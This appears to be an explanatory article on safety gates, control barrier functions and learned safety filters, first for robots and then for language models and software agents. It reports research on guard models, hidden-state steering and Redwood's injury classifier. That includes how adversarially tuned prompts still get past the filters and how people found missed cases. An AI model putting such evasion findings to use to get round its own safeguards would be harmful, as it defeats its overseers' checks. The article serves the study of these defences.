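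Another weakness is in how they calculate φ. A case with almost no uncertainty but a noticeable error produces a huge ratio of error to uncertainty, so they discard calibration cases whose uncertainty is more than one standard deviation from the average. This removed about 15% of the 40,000 cases for SCOD. Keeping nearly all the cases more than doubled φ for distance and reduced the share of runs that reached the goal from 96% to 28%. However, some of the discarded cases are confident mistakes, which a margin based on uncertainty handles worst.

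A second simulation tested a four-legged robot whose detector had learned from clear images of a sphere. The obstacle was a cube in fog, and a controller deliberately steered the robot toward it. The robot hit the cube in 97 of 100 runs when it used the ordinary barrier function and in none when it used either version of ATOM-CBF. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test doesn't show how much the wider margin would interfere with useful work.

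### Widening the margin with distance from the data

If there is a limit on how fast the quantity the detector estimates can change, the gate can calculate a worst-case error without an uncertainty score. The earlier sampling argument bounds the error at a new state by eᵢ + (L + 1)·r, where eᵢ is the error at the nearest tested state, r is the distance to that state and L is an upper bound on the network's slope. This bound grows as the robot moves away from the tested states.

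In the corridor example, the detector learned the distance to a hazard at 0 m from positions up to 5 m, and its score kept rising all the way to a second hazard at 20 m. With no error at 5 m and L = 1, the worst-case error at position x is 2(x − 5). Subtracting this from the score x gives a lower bound on the true distance:

> true distance ≥ 10 − x

At 7 m, the robot is at least 3 m from any hazard. The bound reaches zero at 10 m, so a gate that uses it stops the robot just before that point. If the nearest hazard to the 5 m mark is 5 m away, there could be a hazard at the 10 m mark but not between the two marks. The robot never reaches the hazard at 20 m, but it also can't use the safe stretch beyond 10 m until someone collects data there.

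Ataei and colleagues derive bounds of this type for a network that combines ordinary layers with splines, smooth curves fitted through chosen training points. Their method, K-DAREK, uses the distance to the nearest of these points to calculate how wrong the prediction could be. It runs about four times as fast as an ensemble of similar networks. In a simulation where several machines had to avoid one another, it reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%.

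The remaining collisions show that a bound on the detector's error doesn't make the whole system safe. The bound also requires a known limit on how fast the true function can change. This limit is 1 for distance to a wall, but nobody knows it for "distance to a spill" in a camera's latent space. If engineers guess too low, the bound can be wrong, and if they guess too high, the gate will refuse almost everything outside the training data.

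### Correcting the threshold from observed errors

A robot gets some feedback while it works. It predicts the next latent, acts, and then receives a new image to compare with the prediction. *Adaptive conformal inference* uses such comparisons to adjust the gate's allowance for error, q, at every step. Let p be the share of steps on which the error may exceed q, and pₜ a working level that starts at p. The program sets q so that a share 1 − pₜ of past errors are no larger than q. After each step, it updates the level:

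> pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η·(p − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded q and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With p = 0.2 and η = 0.05, the level falls by 0.04 after each error above q and rises by 0.01 after every other step. A lower level means a larger allowance, so the gate becomes stricter after errors above q and gradually relaxes when predictions are accurate.

This rule limits the long-run error rate even if new cases don't resemble old ones. Once the level falls to zero or below, the allowance becomes infinite and no error can exceed it, so the level has to rise again. In this example, errors can therefore exceed the allowance at most 0.2·T + 5 times in T steps, and the limit on the error rate approaches 20% as T grows.

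Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the rule to a latent safety filter. Their method, ACoFi, first uses the critic to score the proposed action. After the robot has acted, the program uses the new image to recompute what that score should have been, with the same right-hand side of the discounted safety Bellman equation that serves as the target in training. Only overestimates count as errors. The gate then accepts an action if

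> critic's score > q + γ·ε + (1 − γ)·g

where γ is the discount and g is the present margin. With γ close to 1, this is almost the ordinary rule with ε raised by q.

In two simulated driving tasks, Huriot and colleagues report higher learned safety values and fewer violations than with a fixed threshold, especially outside the training data. They call their guarantee "soft" because it concerns the learned V, not actual failures. It also averages over all steps, including steps when the fallback is in control. If the limit is 10% and the fallback controls the robot 80% of the time, the guarantee would still hold even if half of the accepted actions led to a V below ε.

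Cao and Bansal measure error more directly, as the distance between the latent that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius q. Instead of scoring only the predicted next latent, the gate searches all latents within this radius and uses the lowest V it finds:

> score = the minimum of V(z) over all z within q of the predicted latent

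The radius is small when predictions are accurate, so the score hardly changes, and it grows when they are poor, so the search includes worse outcomes. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The researchers decoded the worst latent the search found in one run, and the resulting image showed the vase toppling.

Cao and Bansal cap the search radius at a value set from calibration recordings, because too large a radius would reach latents that correspond to no real scene. They also start each run at this cap, before the gate has seen any errors. ACoFi instead starts with no allowance, so Huriot and colleagues advise choosing a safe first action.

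In the vase task, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. They also tested the filters after making the world model's predictions worse by changing its time step or delaying its images. Under these conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the scene as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most runs and failed much less often than ACoFi or the ordinary latent filter. It left more runs unfinished than under normal conditions, partly because the task policy had not learned to resume after an intervention.

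They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Each filter had to prevent failures in replays of unsuccessful throws without spoiling replays of successful ones. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, while ACoFi and the ordinary filter prevented few. When the images arrived ten frames late, the best rival prevented half as many failures as the new filter. The search more than doubled the computing time, to about 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

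### Too late for the first failure

A limit on the average error rate gives little assurance against a failure that can happen only once. With p = 0.2, the rule allows up to 25 excess errors in 100 steps (about seven seconds at 15 steps a second). If the gate makes no errors for 999 steps and then lets the car hit a wall, its error rate is 0.1%, far below the limit.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound for their capped radius, but it is loose at the settings they used on the real arm. With a probability of at least 75%, the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius is at most 45% plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. This probability applies to new runs that resemble the calibration recordings, and runs may no longer resemble them once the filter starts intervening. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

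The correction also takes time. Suppose the braking car hits a slippery patch and moves at 3 m/s instead of the predicted 2 m/s. It then needs 1.1 m to stop and travels 0.3 m between checks. If the patch begins 1 m from the wall, the car is already in the unsafe set when the first error appears.

The gate reacts more slowly when it keeps a longer history. Suppose the working level is 0.2 and the gate has recorded 100 small errors before the patch. After one large error, the level falls to 0.16, and q becomes the value that covers 84% of past errors, which is still small because nearly all of those errors are small. q becomes large only after four large errors in a row, and by then the car has travelled 1.2 m. Even if the gate brakes at that moment, the car avoids the wall only if the patch began at least 2.3 m from the wall. With only ten small errors in its history, the gate would react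 after the first large one, and 1.4 m would be enough. But with a short history, one unusual error can make the gate stop the car unnecessarily.

An uncertainty score has an advantage over prediction error here because it can give a warning before anything goes wrong. If the patch looks unlike anything in the recordings, UNISafe may prevent the vehicle from driving onto it, whereas the prediction error stays low until the wheels are on it. But if the patch looks ordinary, the uncertainty score may not give an early warning.

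### When the warning fails with the detector

The slippery-car test by Cao and Bansal shows how a warning signal can fail together with the detector. In the run they describe, the car entered the slippery patch at step 10, but the disagreement among UNISafe's networks hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Across the whole map, the disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside. The networks were all trained on the same recordings, none of which contained a slippery surface, so they all made the same wrong prediction.

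ACoFi's error signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. The signal compares the critic's score with a target that depends on the learned V at the next state. Both come from training on the same wrong world model, so they can match and still be wrong about the car. The distance between predicted and observed latents rose sharply, and the filter that used this distance steered the car away in time. This single example was chosen to illustrate the weakness, but the tomato trials with delayed images showed a similar pattern.

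Disagreement can also fall while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied Dreamer's type of world model, which UNISafe also uses, on four simulated control tasks. It used five extra networks to measure disagreement while the world model predicted up to 50 steps ahead without new images. When the starting point was unfamiliar, the predictions tended to drift back towards latents that were common in training. Disagreement then fell because the networks had trained on many similar latents, even though the prediction had moved away from what would really happen. In a comparison on a similar task, the predictions of models that work directly with positions and speeds became unstable, and disagreement rose with the error.

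Berger and colleagues still found disagreement useful as a single-step measure. This matters for UNISafe because V is the smallest margin along the path, so one step above τ is enough to make the path unsafe, even if disagreement falls afterwards. The danger is a drift in which no step exceeds τ. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative. They observed it in plots of selected runs and don't treat it as definitive.

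Comparing predictions with new images avoids some of these problems, but it still depends on the encoder. If the encoder discards information about an obstacle, the predicted and observed latents can match perfectly while the robot drives into it.

Using more than one signal helps only if the signals fail in different situations, and how they are combined affects whether misses or false alarms fall. FIPER (2025), a method for predicting failures of robot policies, raises an alarm only when a signal from the robot's observations and one from its actions both indicate failure. This helps avoid false alarms, since an unusual view may be harmless and a robot may hesitate between two equally good actions, but it can also miss more failures. Suppose each signal misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe runs, independently of the other. Requiring both reduces false alarms to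 1% but raises misses to 19%. Raising an alarm on either signal would instead give 1% misses and 19% false alarms.

A camera-based aircraft landing system can instead check its estimates of the aircraft's pose (position and orientation) for consistency. If it locates the four corners of a runway of known size in the image, only certain arrangements of those corners are possible from a real viewpoint. When one corner is badly wrong, no pose will fit all four, and the system can reject the estimate. The check needs no examples of failure and no measure of how unusual the image is. But if the system mistakes a parallel taxiway of similar shape for the runway, all four corners may still fit a pose well, and the check will accept an estimate that would land the aircraft on the taxiway.

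## Do these gates work for language models and software agents?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a software agent turns that text into clicks, messages and payments. Engineers can limit changes to the model's parameters, as Scrivens's ball gate does, or check each thing the model proposes to write or do. Checking proposals is closer to what a robot's gate does, but "distance to failure" is harder to define.

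### Forbidden outcomes and forbidden meanings

A robot's failure set usually consists of physical events such as collisions, but a language model's may be defined by what its text means. "Take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" differ by one word, but only the second is likely to put someone in hospital. Two versions of the same threat may have no words in common. Counting changed words therefore doesn't measure how close a text is to being harmful, and there is no natural unit to use instead.

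Some failures of software agents are defined by outcomes, so the distance to them has a unit. Suppose an agent manages a bank account that must not fall below zero. With $200 in the account, the margin is $200. If the agent has authorised a payment of $250 for tomorrow and can neither cancel it nor add money, the safety value V is −$50. The account is already in the unsafe set a day before it is overdrawn, like the car that is too close to the wall to stop.

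### A gate trained on outcomes

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a gate for failures of this kind called ReGuard, a small language model with about a billion parameters that takes a written description of the situation as input. A language model normally gives every possible next token a number that determines how likely the model is to write it. They retrained the model with the discounted safety Bellman equation, so that these numbers instead estimate the smallest margin that will follow from each answer. The detector's score is the number for the proposed answer, and the fallback is the answer with the highest number. A simulator provides the true margin, which is needed only during training.

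Retraining a language model for a new goal can make it write gibberish. To avoid this, Pandya and colleagues restrict its choice to tokens that are reasonably likely under the original model. The usual remedy, a penalty for departing from the original model, would shift the scores, and the gate relies on a score of zero marking the edge of safety.

The researchers first tested ReGuard on a simulated car with a fixed speed of 10 m/s. Every half second, the controller chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car must avoid two round obstacles, stay on the track and reach the far end, so they added reaching the goal to the training equation. Each system in the table steered the car for the whole run.

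| Controller | Goal reached | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network given the exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that network | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's performance was fairly close to that of the network given the exact position, so a written description was enough to learn good avoidance. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less informative because neither was trained on this task, whereas ReGuard had trained for 66 hours on a track with the obstacles in the same two places.

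The researchers also tested ReGuard as a detector. Its F1 score for recognising states that could still be saved was 0.99, compared with 0.78 for the best untrained model and 0.29 for GPT-5. They then checked whether ReGuard's own fallback could keep the car safe after each proposed action. ReGuard passed 99% of the actions its fallback could recover from, but despite its near-perfect F1 score, it also passed 44% of those its fallback couldn't. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its fallback. The gate used an ε of zero, so a higher margin might have caught more of these unsafe actions. GPT-5 made the opposite error and passed only 2% of safe actions.

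Next, ReGuard served as a gate for Llama models of several sizes that drove the car without special training. The same gate gave every model a higher success rate than the rival gates did. One rival was a version of the guard model Llama Guard, retrained to detect whether the next step would cause a crash. Pairing this detector with the language model that had copied the exact-position network hardly improved the success rate, although that language model reached the goal in 82% of runs when it steered throughout. The detector looked only one step ahead, so it often handed over control too late to prevent a crash.

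### Advice as a fallback

In a third kind of test, ReGuard could only give advice to a driver, played by another language model. The fallback was therefore a sentence, which had to make sense as well as be safe. To choose each token, the researchers combined the original model's number with the safety score:

> probability of a token ∝ exp(original number + 38 × safety score)

With this weight, a token that scores 0.1 higher on safety becomes about 45 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

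ReGuard gave advice when the score of the driver's intended action fell below a small threshold ε. With a cooperative driver, failures fell from 55% to 25% of runs, and ReGuard gave advice at 62% of steps. A second driver did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent. With that driver, failures fell only from 68% to 57% of runs, even though ReGuard gave advice at 72% of steps.

These figures are weak evidence of whether ReGuard could work out good advice by itself, because its prompt included the correct action, calculated by the network that received the exact position. The prompt also stated that the second driver would respond only to urgency. ReGuard only had to decide when to give the advice and how to phrase it.

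### A shopping cart with a deadline

The shopping test used a simulated online shop with a $50 budget. The cart started over budget, and the agent could remove up to five items before checkout. The margin was the budget minus the cart total, and only its value at checkout counted.

Suppose the cart holds seven items priced at $40, $35, $30, $25, $20, $18 and $15. The best strategy is to remove the five most expensive, which leaves $33, so V is +$17. An agent that starts with the cheapest items gets into trouble while its margin appears to improve:

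| Items removed so far | Present margin | Best possible margin at checkout |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$133 | +$17 |
| $15 | −$118 | +$12 |
| $15, $18 | −$100 | +$5 |
| $15, $18, $20 | −$80 | −$5 |

After the third removal, the order is certain to exceed the budget, although the agent can still remove two items.

ReGuard stayed within the budget for seven of eight starting carts. Without training on the task, three Llama models managed four or five, and GPT-4o managed seven. With only eight carts, the difference between five and seven could be due to chance. The task doesn't need a learned detector, since always removing the most expensive item gives the lowest possible total. The test shows that a small language model can learn this kind of planning from the text of a web page, but not that an agent would need such a gate to stay within a budget.

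### When refusal is safe

Pandya and colleagues argue that most guardrails for language models are incomplete because they can only block an output. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to steer causes the crash. In their driving test, the version of Llama Guard without a recovery policy had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused. The researchers rightly call this cheating, since the car can't brake.

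A real car can usually brake, however, and braking is often a good way to refuse. In the shopping test, a guardrail that blocked the checkout button would have left the carts over budget, but the agent would have bought nothing and the user could have fixed the cart later. The simulation rules this out by checking out automatically after a fixed number of actions, which ordinary online shops don't do. In an ordinary shop, a recovery policy helps complete the purchase more than it protects the user's money.

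Refusal is therefore one possible fallback, and whether it is safe depends on what happens if the agent does nothing, which can change during a task. Suppose an agent is switching a user's home insurance. Refusing to start leaves the old policy in force, but if the gate blocks the purchase of a new policy after the agent has cancelled the old one, the user is uninsured. A detector that estimates V would ideally refuse the cancellation unless the purchase was sure to follow, whereas a filter that judges each action separately could approve the cancellation and then block the purchase.

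If a system only writes text, refusing usually does no harm beyond leaving the user without an answer. The reason to add a recovery policy is then to make the system more useful, and a simple fallback may be enough.

### A threshold on written text

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a gate with such a fallback. A language model trained on fan fiction added one sentence to three-sentence story excerpts, and the gate had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injury as an arbitrary, harmless stand-in for catastrophes that an AI system must never cause. The detector was a classifier with 304 million parameters, trained on text that people had labelled. When it rejected a sentence, the system generated another.

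The classifier scores risk, so a lower threshold is stricter. The researchers lowered the threshold as far as they could without making the stories noticeably worse, rather than setting it from a permitted miss rate. Human raters compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, and the researchers required them to prefer the filtered ones at least 48% of the time, after allowing for sampling error. A rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. With the final classifier, the filter could reject every continuation that scored above 0.18%, and raters still preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time. The score shouldn't be read as a literal probability, because the training data contained far more injuries than ordinary stories do.

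They then tested the gate on 100,033 new continuations, of which 2,447 (2.4%) contained injuries. The gate missed two of these and rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones. Filtering reduced the share of continuations that contained injuries from about one in 41 to about one in 37,000. Because there were only two misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

A strict threshold was practical because one harmless sentence could usually replace another. The system also had time to try again, unlike a car near a wall. But each new attempt is another chance for the gate to miss an injury. If a story leads almost inevitably to an injury and the gate independently misses each one with a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one gets through within 100 attempts is nearly 10%.

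Ziegler and colleagues had hoped to improve reliability further with *adversarial training*, in which people look for injuries that the classifier misses and the researchers add them to its training data. This roughly doubled the time people needed to find a miss, from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested changes. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the classifier without this training also missed two of the 2,447 injuries. Ziegler told the podcast host Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes. The low miss rate applied to text that nobody had written to fool the classifier, and someone trying to fool it could still succeed in about half an hour.

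Later, developers built guard models such as Llama Guard to screen for a wide range of harmful content. The scores these models produce can be badly calibrated. Guard models are also often language models themselves, so running one alongside the main model takes extra time. More recent detectors save time by reading the main model's activations as it generates text.

### Steering hidden states

For each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, which serves as the latent here. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a control barrier function b on these states. Their method, BarrierSteer, uses b to change what the model writes by adjusting the hidden state and letting the model continue from there, rather than switching to a separate fallback.

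The training data are complete responses labelled safe or unsafe. Every token gets the label of its whole response, so even the polite opening words of a harmful answer are labelled unsafe. Training uses a hinge loss, as for the spill classifier, so a score of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any particular distance from harmful text.

At run time, the method treats the change from the previous token's hidden state to the present one as a movement u. If the present state's score is below ε, it looks for the movement closest to the original one that satisfies

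> slope of b × u + α·(b − ε) ≥ 0

This is the usual barrier condition, with one token as the unit of time. The solution is a simple formula, so a correction takes about 2.4 milliseconds per token. The closest earlier method, SaP, needs 140 milliseconds or more because it searches for each correction step by step.

The main tests used ε = 0 and α = 0.01. If the score falls from 0.1 to −0.1 in one step, the condition instead requires a rise of at least 0.001 from 0.1, so the correction brings the score to about 0.101. If the score falls from −0.3 to −0.5, the correction raises it only to about −0.295, which is still unsafe. With this α, the method mostly cancels the latest drop in the score and does little to make an already unsafe state safe.

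Even so, BarrierSteer greatly reduced harmful responses in tests on four language models. The first results column below covers prompts written to get harmful answers, with new requests but the same prompt styles as in training. An automatic classifier judged these responses. The second column covers prompts that a program had tuned against the model with its defence switched on. Each cell shows the rate of harmful responses, first without BarrierSteer, then with it.

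| Model | Harmful responses | Harmful responses to tuned prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% |

For Gemma, the method blocked every harmful response to familiar kinds of prompt, but more than half of the tuned prompts still worked, so the first column alone can overstate how well the method protects a model. All four models are also small by current standards.

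General knowledge scores hardly changed, but Qwen solved 13% of school mathematics problems, down from 25%. Three other steering methods caused a similar drop, so the cause may be something all four methods share rather than the barrier itself.

Raising α has much the same drawback as raising ε in a robot's gate. On Qwen, increasing α from 0.01 to 0.1 cut harmful responses to tuned prompts from 25% to 13%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 60%. At an α of 1, the model refused 77% of harmless prompts.

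### Combining several barriers

Tran and colleagues also trained 14 separate barriers for Qwen, one for each type of harm, such as fraud or violence. To apply them together, they used a smooth version of the minimum:

> B = −(1/κ) · ln( e^(−κ·b₁) + e^(−κ·b₂) + … + e^(−κ·b₁₄) )

B is never higher than the lowest of the 14 scores, so a positive B means every barrier is satisfied. B depends on all 14 scores when κ is small and is almost equal to the lowest score when κ is large.

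In this test, the original model gave harmful responses to 22.8% of prompts. A single barrier reduced that rate to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. The researchers take this as evidence that barriers can be trained separately and combined as needed.

The low rate of harmful responses may come more from strong, constant steering than from an accurate combined boundary. B can't exceed the average of the 14 scores minus ln(14)/κ, which is 264 at the κ of 0.01 used here. Unless the scores average more than 264, B is negative even when all 14 barriers classify the state as safe, so the method steers at every token. The test also used an α of 1, the strength at which Qwen refused most harmless prompts in the other test. When κ was 50 and B was close to the true minimum, the rate of harmful responses was 7.6%, worse than with an average single barrier.

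### Safe hidden states and unsafe text

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition, but they state that this gives no worst-case guarantee about the text. The proof is about the learned barrier and assumes that hidden states move smoothly over one step. A guarantee about the text would require the barrier's safe set to match safe text for every prompt and response, and no finite set of examples can ensure that.

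Even a barrier that classified every recorded state correctly could let unsafe text through. BarrierSteer acts on layer 20, and the later layers continue to process the state before the model produces a token. Token selection is usually partly random, so the same hidden state can lead to different words. A state that looks unsafe can also lead to a harmless answer, which the method then changes unnecessarily.

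The training labels can also conflict. If a harmful answer and a harmless one to the same prompt begin with the same sentence, their hidden states are identical up to the end of that sentence, but the training data label one set unsafe and the other safe. No barrier can satisfy both labels. At best, it can estimate how often such an opening leads to harm, and a hinge loss doesn't train it to do that.

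A text classifier avoids part of this gap because it reads what the model has written, but the same text can have different consequences. "Order 100 units" may be a routine purchase or may empty the account, depending on the balance. ReGuard's training accounts for this by taking the margin from the simulated outcome. This works only where a simulator can calculate the outcome reliably, which Pandya and colleagues describe as an open challenge for many kinds of agent. It is hard to see how a simulator could do this for a conversation that might mislead someone over several weeks.

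### A strict margin for an idealised model

An ordinary barrier, with ε at zero, permits states right at the edge of the safe set. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that keeps a fixed minimum distance from the edge. Suppose a classifier gives the last token a toxicity score, and the limit is 0.5. The clearance h is 0.5 minus the score. An ordinary barrier would allow a score of 0.499, because h is still above zero. The new filter requires h to stay above an ε of 0.1 and to recover towards a target of 0.3 whenever it is below that target.

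It does this with a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that becomes infinite at the margin:

> W(h) = ln( h / (h − ε) )

The penalty is 0.41 at the target, 0.69 at a clearance of 0.2 and 2.4 at 0.11. The filter makes any excess over the target's penalty shrink at a rate set by a constant β:

> dW/dt ≤ −β·( W(h) − W(0.3) )

With β = 2, a clearance of 0.2 has to grow by at least 0.115 per unit of time. Since the penalty stays finite, h can never reach ε. Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower.

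The proof applies to a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In this version, the state changes continuously through the layers, and there is no random choice of tokens. The filter can change only the first token, but toxicity depends on the last, so the filter affects the clearance indirectly, as a car's brake affects position by changing speed. The proof therefore requires that if the clearance starts below the target, it is already rising fast enough.

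The first token must also be able to influence the last one in every direction. For any single state, almost all parameter settings allow this. But the exceptions can differ from state to state, so engineers have to check the condition for each trained model, over the whole region where the filter operates. Within that region, the classifier's slope must never be zero, and the filter must be able to make corrections of any size. The guarantee ends if the state leaves the region.

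The classifier must also be smooth. If it isn't, engineers can use a smooth approximation and reduce the margin by the largest difference between the approximation and the original. With a margin of 0.1 and a difference of at most 0.03, the real clearance is at least 0.07. The one-line proof that ε must cover the detector's error uses the same reasoning.

The simulation had just two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. Toxicity was one minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a chosen safe direction. It reaches the limit of 0.5 at 60 degrees from that direction, and the strict margin begins at about 53 degrees. Here ε can be expressed in a natural unit, as about seven degrees, but only because the researchers defined toxicity as a function of an angle.

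In 150 runs, the median smallest clearance was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier. Neither filter let toxicity exceed the limit, but 1.3% of runs with the new filter entered the margin, which should be impossible according to the proof. This is probably because the simulation applies corrections at intervals, whereas the proof is for continuous ones. The new filter also used about 56 times as much control effort. When the researchers added disturbances of size 0.1 to the corrections, toxicity exceeded the limit in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. At twice that size, the figures were 65% and 78%.

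Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models. Even within the simulation, the ordinary barrier had its boundary at a toxicity of 0.5, not 0.4, so the results can't show whether the new function works better than moving an ordinary barrier inwards by the same ε.
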